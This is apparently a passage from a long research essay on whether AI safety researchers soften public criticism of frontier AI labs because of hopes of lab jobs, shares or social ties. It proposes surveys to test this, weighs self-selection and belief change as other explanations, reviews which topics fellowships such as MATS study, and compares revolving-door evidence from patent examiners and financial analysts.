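Published criticism of a lab doesn't show how many other researchers hold similar views but keep quiet. Ten researchers who publish harsh essays about a lab might be most of the twelve who hold such views, or a small fraction of two hundred. The essays would look the same in either case, and collecting more of them wouldn't show which was true.

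A randomised survey could measure how much safety researchers change what they say about the labs when their names are attached. A university with no ties to the labs would ask them to judge several statements, such as "Anthropic's safety plan is good enough for it to train its next model." Participants would agree at the start that their answers might be published under their names. A lottery would then assign half of them to answer publicly and half anonymously, and they would learn which before answering. The lottery would make the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance would come from attaching names.

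If 50% of the anonymous group and 35% of the named group called Anthropic's plan inadequate, criticism would be 15 percentage points less common in public than in private. Some of that gap might be ordinary politeness, so the survey could include the same statement about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that few participants would hope to join. If the gap for DeepSeek were 5 points, the other 10 would probably reflect something particular to Anthropic, such as jobs, model access or friendships.

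To separate these causes, the survey would first ask everyone in confidence whether they would accept a job at Anthropic, need access to its models or have close friends there. It would also test the third premise by asking how a critical article would change their chances of being hired. If only the people who wanted jobs became kinder to Anthropic when answering under their own names, career incentives would be a likely cause. If people who would never work there showed the same change, access or friendship would be a better explanation.

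The survey would need about 340 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap. MATS has trained 631, so just over half would have to take part, but only 46% replied to its 2024 alumni survey. Testing whether the gap differs between people who want lab jobs and everyone else would take roughly four times as many participants, so several fellowships would have to cooperate.

The most worried researchers might refuse to risk having their names published. They could instead take part in what social scientists call a list experiment. Half would see four harmless statements, such as "I have visited London." The other half would see the same four plus "I have decided not to publish a criticism of a lab because I might want to work there." Each person would report only how many statements were true of them, not which ones. If the two groups averaged 1.9 and 2.2, the difference would mean that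 about 30% of the researchers had withheld criticism because they might want a job at the lab. With 340 participants, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 20 points, so the test could detect this self-censorship only if it were common.

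## Hiring, self-selection and changed beliefs as other explanations

A safety researcher who praises Anthropic both in public and in an anonymous survey isn't censoring themselves. Lab staff could sincerely think better of the labs than other researchers do for at least three reasons. People who think lab work is harmful may not apply, labs may hire applicants who share their view of the mission, and people may come to think better of a lab after joining.

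If these reasons explained all the mildness, researchers' public and private opinions would match, and the fifth premise of the argument would be false. Readers could still get a one-sided picture, because the people with the most inside knowledge of a lab would mostly approve of it.

### People who think lab work is harmful stay out

Suppose a field has 100 safety researchers, half of whom think that working at a lab does more harm than good. Five of those 50 take lab jobs, and so do 25 of the other 50. The labs then have 30 safety researchers, of whom 25 (83%) approve of lab work. Of the 70 outside the labs, only 25 (36%) approve. The two groups disagree sharply even though no one has hidden or changed their opinion.

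Researchers are divided on whether to work at frontier AI labs. Joe Rogero, who works in communications at MIRI, published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* in June 2025 for software engineers who had asked him whether they should. His answer is always no. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours gives a more mixed answer in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published in 2023 and substantially revised in August 2024. It thinks some lab jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risks of AI, but many others could do serious harm.

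Rogero's first premise is that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines closer. 80,000 Hours largely agrees. It thinks most lab jobs, including those in sales and HR, speed up this work, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also rejects the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway, because the person a lab chooses is probably better at it than the runner-up.

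He then argues that no lab is on track to make such machines safe, so building them faster brings human extinction closer. 80,000 Hours also sees very substantial risks, but thinks a responsible lab could reduce them by setting an example. Anthropic created its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. This is decent evidence that labs copy each other, but weaker evidence that they become safer, because the policies are voluntary and a lab can revise its own.

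The sharpest disagreement is over safety jobs. Rogero thinks most safety research at labs either improves the product or gives the company an excuse to keep building. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer. Many researchers consider this a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. It also points out that researchers inside a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators.

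One reader replied to Rogero that even a 20% chance of labs building safe superintelligence would make joining worthwhile, because raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement. Another answered that a person who joined might also help the lab move faster, leaving researchers elsewhere less time to find a solution. Nobody can measure either effect, so well-informed people can easily disagree about whether to join.

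Rogero also doubts that staff can change a lab from within. He expects labs to keep their most sensitive information from junior employees. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, so they may wait too long for evidence that nobody could dismiss. He reports that some lab employees say privately that they plan to raise the alarm if they see imminent danger. Such people might say little in public for now, even if the lab hasn't changed their minds and they aren't worried about their next job. 80,000 Hours agrees that hoping to influence a lab's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it could be a bonus.

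His last premise is that anyone good enough to do machine learning research at a lab can probably do good research elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommends many of the same alternatives, but thinks labs' control of the technology still gives their staff an advantage in some work. METR's access to the labs' internal models has since reduced that advantage in risk assessment.

Both sides have ties of their own. Rogero lists MIRI, his employer, among the places to apply. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Neither tie makes either side's arguments wrong, and the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

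People who accept Rogero's argument won't apply to labs, and he advises those already there to leave. The more people he persuades, the more favourable to labs the remaining staff will be. Some researchers also stay out because they want to speak freely. After a period working with OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he expected to remain mainly an academic, and that he never wanted to have to speak for an organisation or censor what he said about the central problems he was working on. If many researchers choose as he did, labs will end up with people who care less about commenting in public, so readers can infer little about their opinions from their silence.

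### Labs hire people who share their view of the mission

Recruiters can widen the difference. Suppose 60 people apply to a lab, of whom 40 approve of its mission and 20 have serious doubts. If the lab hires half of the first group and a quarter of the second, it gets 20 supporters and 5 doubters. The share of supporters rises from 67% of applicants to 80% of new staff.

80,000 Hours warns applicants that lab employees who describe the good their company does are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", though it thinks most of them are being honest. It gives no hiring figures, and "selected" could refer to employees' own decisions to join as well as the lab's hiring decisions.

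A lab has ordinary reasons to prefer people who believe in its mission. They may work harder, stay longer and be less likely to leak its secrets. Many charities and political campaigns also choose staff partly for their commitment to the cause, and few people would call those staff dishonest for praising it.

At least one lab doesn't require the people it hires to agree with their colleagues about the danger of AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He writes that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not currently let any of them try. He believes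 he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic.

He also thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. If Anthropic selects for opinions, it may care more about whether people think the company should exist than about how dangerous they think AI is. One case can't establish that, and a lab might tolerate more disagreement from a well-known philosopher than from a recent MATS fellow.

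Hiring for shared views can also produce insincere agreement. Once applicants hear that doubters do badly in interviews, some will hide their doubts, much like Prendergast's yes-men. The lab then hires both people who agree with it and people who pretend to, and interviewers can't easily tell them apart.

### People change their minds after they join

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against lab jobs because colleagues can change a person's views for reasons that the person wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It still advises lab staff to keep friends outside the company and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. It also thinks the people best suited to these jobs are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This criterion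 is sensible but hard to apply, because people are poor judges of how easily others influence them. Ben Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, again stressed the importance of peer effects and of questioning one's own motives in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution.

Safety researchers can also influence their colleagues. In an argument over whether 80,000 Hours should advertise lab jobs, one commenter said that people building more powerful models would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worried about it.

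Carlsmith describes in unusual detail how a lab job might affect his judgement. He expected Anthropic to be a very specific environment, perhaps an echo chamber, and thought people readily absorb the beliefs of those around them. He had already published many of his main views about AI and planned to stay in touch with people who held different ones. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he didn't see a strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

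That refusal is reasonable, since promising never to be persuaded would mean promising to ignore good arguments. Yet someone whose judgement had slowly become distorted would probably trust their own conclusions as much as someone persuaded by good arguments. Carlsmith's earlier writing is therefore a valuable safeguard, because other people can compare it with what he says later, but most junior researchers join a lab without such a record.

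Carlsmith also agreed terms for public writing before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps its communications staff informally updated about his plans. He still expected social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to restrict him somewhat, and said that no longer being able to do the writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. In December 2025 and January 2026 he published a talk and an essay on how human-like AI systems should be. This suggests that the terms left him real freedom to write about AI, though it is weak evidence about his freedom to criticise Anthropic.

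Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith called its former secret non-disparagement agreements bad and said he thought one of its public explanations of them had been misleading. He had also heard complaints of groupthink and of overconfidence about how far the company would put safety before profit, and planned to make up his mind once he had seen the culture for himself. He wrote that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic or to speak out every time he disagreed with it. If he later said nothing about a controversy, his silence therefore wouldn't show that he agreed with the company or was afraid of it.

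One reader thought the essay read like a complete argument for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. An outsider has no good way to tell which reader is right, because someone who talked himself into the job could write the same essay as someone who weighed the reasons honestly.

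### Whether shares or colleagues matter more

When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was accepting shares, he agreed in the replies to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the conflict of interest was real, especially if Anthropic ever had to consider dropping out of the AI race. But he said the shares could pay for large donations, and he also valued what they could do for his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work. He planned to accept them for the time being and give them up if he later decided the downsides were too great.

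An Anthropic employee said that the value of their own shares hardly affected their decisions. They had pledged half of the shares to charity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the rest when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought their social and professional surroundings had a vastly larger effect, and guessed that even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much as the shares.

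Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders were entitled to disbelieve them, which is fair, because a person's own account of their biases is weak evidence either way. The employee also admitted that pledging shares to charity doesn't remove bias, since a donor still wants the donation to be large. Many colleagues plan to give to similar causes, so even an employee with no shares could have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

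If the employee is right about surroundings, removing the shares would not solve most of the problem. A third reader concluded instead that lab staff should refuse the shares and also have an explicit plan for resisting their friends' influence.

Shaya Zarkesh, the former Anthropic researcher who wrote to his old colleagues in December 2026, has said that he saw his own motivated reasoning only after he left. Motivated reasoning means arguing oneself into a conclusion one already wants to reach. An anonymous survey would not have detected this while he worked there, because he would have answered sincerely. Leaving can also distort judgement, because people who have given up a good job have a reason to believe they were wrong to stay so long.

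### When people trust a lab because they know it better

Staff can also come to trust a lab because they have learned more about it. Outsiders mostly hear about broken promises and resignations, since safety reviews that work as intended rarely make the news. Someone who has seen a cautious colleague win an argument about a release in a confidential meeting has a good reason to trust the company more. Dismissing that person's opinion as bias would mean ignoring some of the best evidence available.

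Jacob Coxon's resignation offers some support for this. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, so his remark that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety carries some weight, although he had little time there to observe this.

Inside knowledge can also reduce trust. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had been at OpenAI since 2021, told colleagues when he resigned that the previous year's events had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. If staff changed their beliefs mainly because of what they learned, they should grow more trusting at well-run labs and less trusting at badly run ones, whereas if colleagues and shares were the main influence, they should grow more trusting nearly everywhere. Departures make this hard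 to check, because people who lose trust often leave, which makes the remaining staff look more trusting than the group that originally joined.

A cleaner test would be to have staff and outside researchers forecast whether a lab will weaken its safety policy in the next year, or publish a full risk assessment before its next release. If staff are more optimistic and more often right, they probably know something that outsiders don't. If they are more optimistic but less accurate, influence is the better explanation. Forecasts can't settle whether the lab should be building such models, which is what Rogero and Carlsmith disagree about.

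### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about safety researchers at a lab. "Private" means what people say when they are sure nobody will identify them.

| Comparison | Self-censorship | Self-selection | Hiring for shared views | Changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private views of applicants, against those of the whole field | Same | More favourable | Same | Same |
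| Private views of people hired, against those of rejected applicants | Same | Same | More favourable | Same |
| Private views after a year in the job, against the same people's views before | Same | Same | Same | More favourable |
| Signed answers, against anonymous ones | More favourable | Same | Same | Same |
| Views after leaving for an unrelated reason, against views in the job | Harsher in public, same in private | Same | Same | Same if they had learned something, perhaps harsher if colleagues or shares had swayed them |

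Several of these causes probably operate at once. Self-selection has the strongest evidence, because people like Rogero and Aaronson explain publicly why they stay out. Zarkesh's remark and Carlsmith's worries make it likely that beliefs change in at least some cases. The evidence for hiring by opinion is weaker and is mostly a careers adviser's impression.

More public information exists about researchers who have left than about those who stayed, but it rarely shows whether critics such as Benton and Zarkesh had been holding back their criticism or had changed their minds. Researchers who resign over safety are also the most likely to have become critical, so they can't represent all their former colleagues.

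Fellowships avoid part of this difficulty because everyone leaves on a fixed date. An independent university could survey applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program in confidence before they hear the result and again a year later, then compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 60% of each group trusted Anthropic at the start, and a year later 75% of the fellows and 62% of the others did. Trust would have risen by 15 percentage points among the fellows and 2 among the others, so the programme would account for about 13 points of the fellows' increase.

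Disappointment could make the rejected applicants less trusting, which would exaggerate the effect. Including MATS fellows whose mentors work outside the labs would help check for this. The university would also have to convince applicants that Anthropic would never see their answers, or the first round would measure self-censorship as well.

A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Well-paid jobs outside the labs and anonymous reporting would make it safer for people to voice criticism they already hold, but neither would change the mind of someone who sincerely admires Anthropic. If sceptics never join the labs, a government that wants a balanced view has to consult people outside them, however freely lab staff can speak. A lab that hires only believers could recruit some known critics. Fixed terms and regular work with outside groups might help if the main problem is colleagues'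 influence.

Some remedies could make another problem worse. In his replies about shares, Carlsmith considered whether labs should pay safety staff entirely in cash. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value would remove one source of bias. But if safety staff gave up their shares and received nothing in return, their jobs would pay far less than jobs building more powerful models. Carlsmith thought many strong researchers care somewhat about safety and also about money, so the lower pay could push them towards building the models instead.

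## Which risks get studied when a lab is the likely employer

A fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic can improve their chances, without hiding any opinions, by choosing a topic that Anthropic hires people to study. Suppose the fellow is equally interested in interpretability and in how a lab's board could stop an unsafe release. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, so the fellow chooses interpretability, does honest work and publishes all of it. The fellow never writes any criticism of Anthropic's board, so there is none to suppress. An anonymous survey wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the fellow has no hidden opinions to report.

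This does no harm if labs want the research the public most needs, and labs do know a lot about which technical problems are urgent. But if many fellows make the same choice, an important subject could be left with hardly anyone working on it.

### How fellows end up with their topics

Fellows mostly choose from what mentors offer, so what they study depends heavily on which mentors are chosen. For the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted a total of 223 fellows. MATS had room for about 80 fellows. It invited some 30 people to advise on which mentors to choose, and 12 were available. They came from labs' safety teams, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers. MATS generally accepted mentors whom the advisers rated 7 out of 10 or higher. It also took some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it suspected its advisers were biased.

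Lab staff had a say in MATS's choice of mentors but didn't control it. MATS took advisers' conflicts of interest into account but didn't publish the advisers' names. One reader replied that MATS would have to be more specific about the advisers, or ideally name them, to earn people's trust. MATS doesn't seem to have simply favoured labs. Labs had many of the leading interpretability teams, yet relatively few applicants in that field became mentors. Applicants in evaluations and oversight were chosen at higher rates.

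In the Anthropic Fellows Program the company makes these choices itself. Anthropic tells fellows that they will work on a project "aligned with our research priorities". For the cohort that began in July 2026, it listed these safety topics:

- supervising models that are more capable than people
- keeping models harmless in unfamiliar or hostile situations, which includes AI control
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how misbehaviour arises
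- interpretability
- the possible welfare of AI systems

A company is entitled to pay for the research it wants, but its list of research topics is poor evidence of which risks are greatest. A fellow who wanted to study whether Anthropic should stop training larger models would have no obvious mentor.

Fellowships also train people for the jobs that exist. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in the field so that MATS could keep up with employers' needs. The labs' safety teams had long lists of experiments to run and mainly wanted "iterators", people who can quickly carry out experiments within an existing research programme. Few organisations wanted "connectors", who come up with new programmes.

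According to one report, some growing organisations that needed research managers preferred people with good social skills to people with strong opinions about AI safety strategy, who might not cooperate as readily with the existing leadership. This is fairly direct evidence that some employers pass over people with awkward opinions. But it comes from a few interviews, and the report uses "growing" for technical groups of 10 to 30 people, which are much smaller than the labs.

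MATS did another 23 interviews in late 2025. Employers still mostly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Some also wanted mentors to give each fellow a standard written evaluation, which would include a grade for research taste, the ability to pick promising problems. That would help employers, but a fellow whose mentor will grade their choice of problems has a good reason to choose ones the mentor already finds promising.

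Some topics require a job at a lab. The people MATS interviewed said that outsiders can't study how to build a safety measure into a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. For other topics, researchers' belief that they need a lab's access may matter more than the access itself. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. However, some lab employees report having little more access than academics.

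Companies can also shape a field by supporting people who already study convenient subjects, without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of fossil fuel companies that sponsored work on carbon footprints. The researchers can be sincere and their work useful, but the work shifts attention from producers to consumers.

### What MATS fellows study

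Ryan Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution approximate figures for MATS's mix of research in January 2026, which add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Area | Share | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 27% | Test what models can do and how they behave |
| Interpretability | 26% | Work out what happens inside a model |
| Oversight and control | 18% | Supervise models and limit the harm they could do |
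| Agency | 12% | Develop theories of how goal-directed systems act and cooperate |
| Governance | 10% | Study laws, standards and international agreements |
| Security | 9% | Protect models from theft and tampering |

The governance share had barely changed in two years. In the September 2025 headcount from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), nearly half of the posts were non-technical, so MATS is far more technical than the field it supplies.

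Kidd said that the selection committee, which by then had 20 to 40 members, had tended to rate governance proposals fairly low. Many members are governance researchers, so the low ratings don't just reflect prejudice among technical people. He thinks governance research is harder to do well because it is often unclear how anyone could use the results, while technical research offers many more promising directions. Governments will also need technical solutions ready if an accident makes the public demand regulation, and demonstrations of misbehaving models help persuade politicians. Finally, MATS has its main base in a technical hub, and larger programmes already specialise in governance.

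These reasons are sensible, and people could hold them without considering whether a lab would approve. But if good governance research is rare because it is difficult, that is also a reason to train more people to do it. Kidd himself expects "a lot of trouble" at the current pace of development and thinks slowing down is ultimately a job for governments.

The imbalance already exists among applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 and could choose several tracks. The empirical track, which covers most of the hands-on technical work, attracted 76% of them, and policy and strategy attracted 20%. Of the 126 who received offers, 85% had chosen the empirical track and 13% policy and strategy. Selection therefore widened an existing gap. Applicants may have chosen the empirical track because that is where they expect to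 find jobs.

Critics connect interpretability with a lab's preferences more often than any other subject. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe say academics joined in for the more ordinary reason that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

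### What the labs publish

The labs' interests change faster than a cautious fellow might expect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, and none was mainly about AI control or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

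Delaney and colleagues reasoned that labs have most to gain from safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulations or makes their products more useful. They didn't expect labs to become much more interested in model organisms. Two years later, Anthropic listed both model organisms and control as topics for its fellows. A fellow who avoided control in 2024 because they thought it wouldn't lead to a lab job would have been wrong. Redwood Research had become known for its work on control while the labs were publishing almost nothing on it, so outsiders can apparently change what labs want.

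Labs have published much less about harm their products may already be doing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

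The universities did little better, at 6%, and also published nothing on addiction or relationships. The counts rely on keywords, so they will have missed some papers. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry mainly about human extinction. Commercial incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the universities' figure is so close to the companies', although many university researchers also hope to work for a lab. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that both the industry and technical safety researchers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills.

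Research on social media offers a more direct measure of how company ties relate to research topics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently employed, funded or worked with. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, with unusually many in research on how users share misinformation and unusually few in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

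That is the pattern to expect if companies prefer research that puts responsibility on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that industry money caused it, and the companies may have sought out people already studying misinformation. The ties they counted were also past or present, and the hope of a future job could have a weaker effect.

### The subjects most likely to suffer

If researchers avoid work that might annoy a lab, the topics they are most likely to neglect are slowing or halting AI development, lab governance, the concentration of power, and whether a particular lab should exist.

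Research on slowing AI development isn't badly neglected. MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes one autumn 2026 stream on how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on the use of AI chips, and another on data centre inspections and export controls. Any enforceable slowdown would need this work. It is also unlikely to offend the labs, now that more than 1,100 of their employees have asked for tools to pace development.

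Fewer researchers and more campaigners work on halting AI development altogether. MIRI argues for a global treaty, and groups such as PauseAI US try to build public support. A PauseAI US organiser said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners shouldn't trust the industry or let it set the narrative. MATS spends nothing on advocacy because it is a charity and wants to stay politically neutral. But Kidd expected Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, to mentor fellows on questions such as which messages and standards could lead to action.

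Research on the governance of labs is uneven. Auditing has become a recognised specialty with its own MATS stream, although Strauss and colleagues found only about 22 papers on disclosure, audits and standards in their whole sample. Boards, share structures and broken promises don't appear in MATS's descriptions of its policy streams. An outsider wrote the long 2025 post on Anthropic's governance. Such work needs documents and interviews but no access to models, so a fellow could do it on a small budget, but it would be awkward to propose to a mentor who works at the lab being studied.

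The risk of concentrated power is clearly neglected. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the danger that AI could let a few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, escape all checks on their power. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working on this, not all of them full-time, and as of September 2025 it knew of only one public grant programme for such work, worth $4 million. By comparison, its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

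Labs' disapproval may have little to do with this. 80,000 Hours says thinking on the subject is at a very early stage, and publicity could give ideas to people who want to seize power. For now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It also says there are few jobs, which is enough to put off a fellow who needs one, whether or not any lab objects to the topic. Some parts of the problem suit labs, such as testing whether someone has secretly trained a model to serve their own interests. MATS has added streams on how Congress could oversee a government that uses AI heavily, and on how people could avoid losing economic power as AI takes over their work.

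Whether a particular lab should exist is hard to turn into a ten-week project. People such as Joe Rogero and Joe Carlsmith have argued about it in essays, and the answer depends partly on values. Some of the factual questions behind it are easier to study. For instance, Anthropic's defenders say its example makes other labs safer. A fellow could check which of its safety commitments rivals copied, how quickly, and whether they kept them.

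### Whether policy fellowships fill the gap

Kidd named GovAI, IAPS, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship as programmes that focus more deeply on governance than MATS. These programmes should be less exposed to the labs' preferences, because labs offer only a small share of policy jobs, but their fellows still depend on other employers. The few governance specialists in MATS's 2025 interviews wanted people who could build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins. Those skills are useful in a legislature, but hiring for them favours modest proposals, such as incident reporting, over a ban on training larger models.

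A policy manager at a nonprofit, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), funds student fellowships at universities because the manager believes universities are more neutral places for research involving people.

### Popular because tractable

Labs and independent funders may favour the same topics simply because researchers can make progress on them. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they would rather receive more proposals in a few established directions than many speculative new ones. These funders don't sell AI models, yet their preferences resemble the labs'. Kidd also thinks the field's central ideas are still the most promising, though he wants some people to try others.

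Tractability probably explains much of the current mix of research topics. However, a topic becomes tractable partly because people have already invested in it. Interpretability now has software, established methods and dozens of experienced mentors. A newcomer who wants to study lab governance may find none of these, and a committee comparing the two proposals could reasonably prefer interpretability every time. If labs helped choose the early topics, their influence could persist long after everyone started judging proposals purely on merit.

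A fellowship could find out how much career concerns affect applicants' choice of topic by asking them, before they see the list of mentors, what they would study if they had five years of guaranteed pay. Suppose 20% chose lab governance or halting development, but only 5% ended up working on either. The fellowship could ask those who switched, in confidence, why they did. If they couldn't find a mentor, the fellowship could recruit mentors in those subjects. If they couldn't think of a feasible project, the tractability explanation would be right for them. If they were worried about getting a job, more mentors wouldn't help unless somebody also offered jobs in those subjects.

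## What other professions show about judging a future employer

Many people outside AI judge companies that may later hire them, and some leave much better records of their decisions than safety researchers do. US patent examiners make many dated decisions on applications from named firms, and public registers show which firms examiners later joined. Economists have used records like these to measure how the prospect of a job affects judgement.

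The revolving door is the movement of staff between bodies that judge an industry and the companies they judge. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two opposite effects it could have on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US financial markets. The favours hypothesis is that lawyers go easy on companies to please the law firms that could offer them a job, while the display-of-skill hypothesis is that they are especially tough because law firms want to hire people who are good at the work. In theory, career incentives could produce both effects, so only evidence can show which is stronger.

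The evidence is hard to interpret because people who get hired may differ from their colleagues in other ways. An examiner who approves nearly everything will have been lenient to the firm that later hires them, but no more lenient than to other firms. The better studies therefore compare how the same person treated their future employer and everyone else, or how different people judged the same company.

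### Leniency towards future employers

The best evidence of favours to future employers comes from patents. Inventors usually pay a law firm to apply for a patent, and the US Patent and Trademark Office assigns each application more or less at random to an examiner in the right technical group. The examiner sees the law firm's name at the top of the correspondence, and supervisors rarely overrule the examiner's decision. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may pay a new patent attorney as much as $160,000.

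Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms those examiners joined. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them than for other firms. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for differences in how generous examiners are and how successful firms are in general. By that estimate, an examiner who normally grants 67 of every 100 applications would grant about 75 of every 100 from a future employer.

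Several results count against the possibility that examiners simply approved more work from firms they liked and later applied for jobs there, without meaning to do the firms a favour. Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did, by about 5 points on the strictest comparison. They probably didn't know which local firm would have an opening. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old college, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

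The leniency was also greater when jobs were plentiful. The gap between future employers and other firms averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. This comparison rests on only about 15 years of data, so it is less reliable than the main result.

Later patents cited the patents that examiners granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often than others. This suggests that those patents were worse, and that examiners were not approving the applications on merit. Examiners also let future employers keep broader claims. A typical examination adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but future employers had to add 11 to 14 fewer.

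Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think any of this requires a deal. People may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favour. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) makes a similar point about regulators in general. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower might expose, but a regulator and a company can learn what to expect from each other by watching what happened to earlier regulators. An investigation that finds no agreement is therefore weak evidence that nobody did any favours.

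Credit-rating analysts show a smaller effect. Their agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and some analysts leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies they covered.

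Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the inflation was about 10% of a standard deviation, which would be about 0.3 of a notch if the standard deviation were three notches on the rating scale. Better knowledge of the company probably doesn't explain why analysts who were about to join it rated it higher than other agencies did, because market measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

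*The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) studies stock analysts who took jobs at companies they covered. Stock analysts publish profit forecasts, target prices and advice on which shares to buy. In their last year as analysts, those who moved were more optimistic than other analysts about the company that hired them and more pessimistic about companies that didn't.

Lourie can't completely rule out innocent explanations. An analyst who comes to admire one company may sincerely think less of its rivals and then apply to join it. Udland, in *There's A Disturbing Pattern Of Wall Street Analysts Recommending Companies*, describes two relevant findings from an earlier version of the study. The analysts whom companies hired were less accurate than average, so the companies weren't simply choosing the best forecasters. Those who spent at least a year in another job before joining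 a company they had covered showed no change in their final year as analysts. Lourie thought the timing made sincere optimism a less likely explanation, but people may also be most enthusiastic about a company just before they join it.

Stock analysts have to certify that their reports express their own views and disclose when they are seeking a job with a company they cover. *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), an earlier version of Lourie's paper, examined hundreds of reports by analysts who moved to companies they covered and found no such disclosures. Regulators had punished only one analyst for failing to disclose, with a fine of $12,500. A similar rule for safety researchers who hope for a lab job would be even harder to enforce.

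### Strictness and accuracy that win jobs

The study of SEC lawyers by deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. It traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. The favours hypothesis predicts that the lawyers who left for law firms had been softer.

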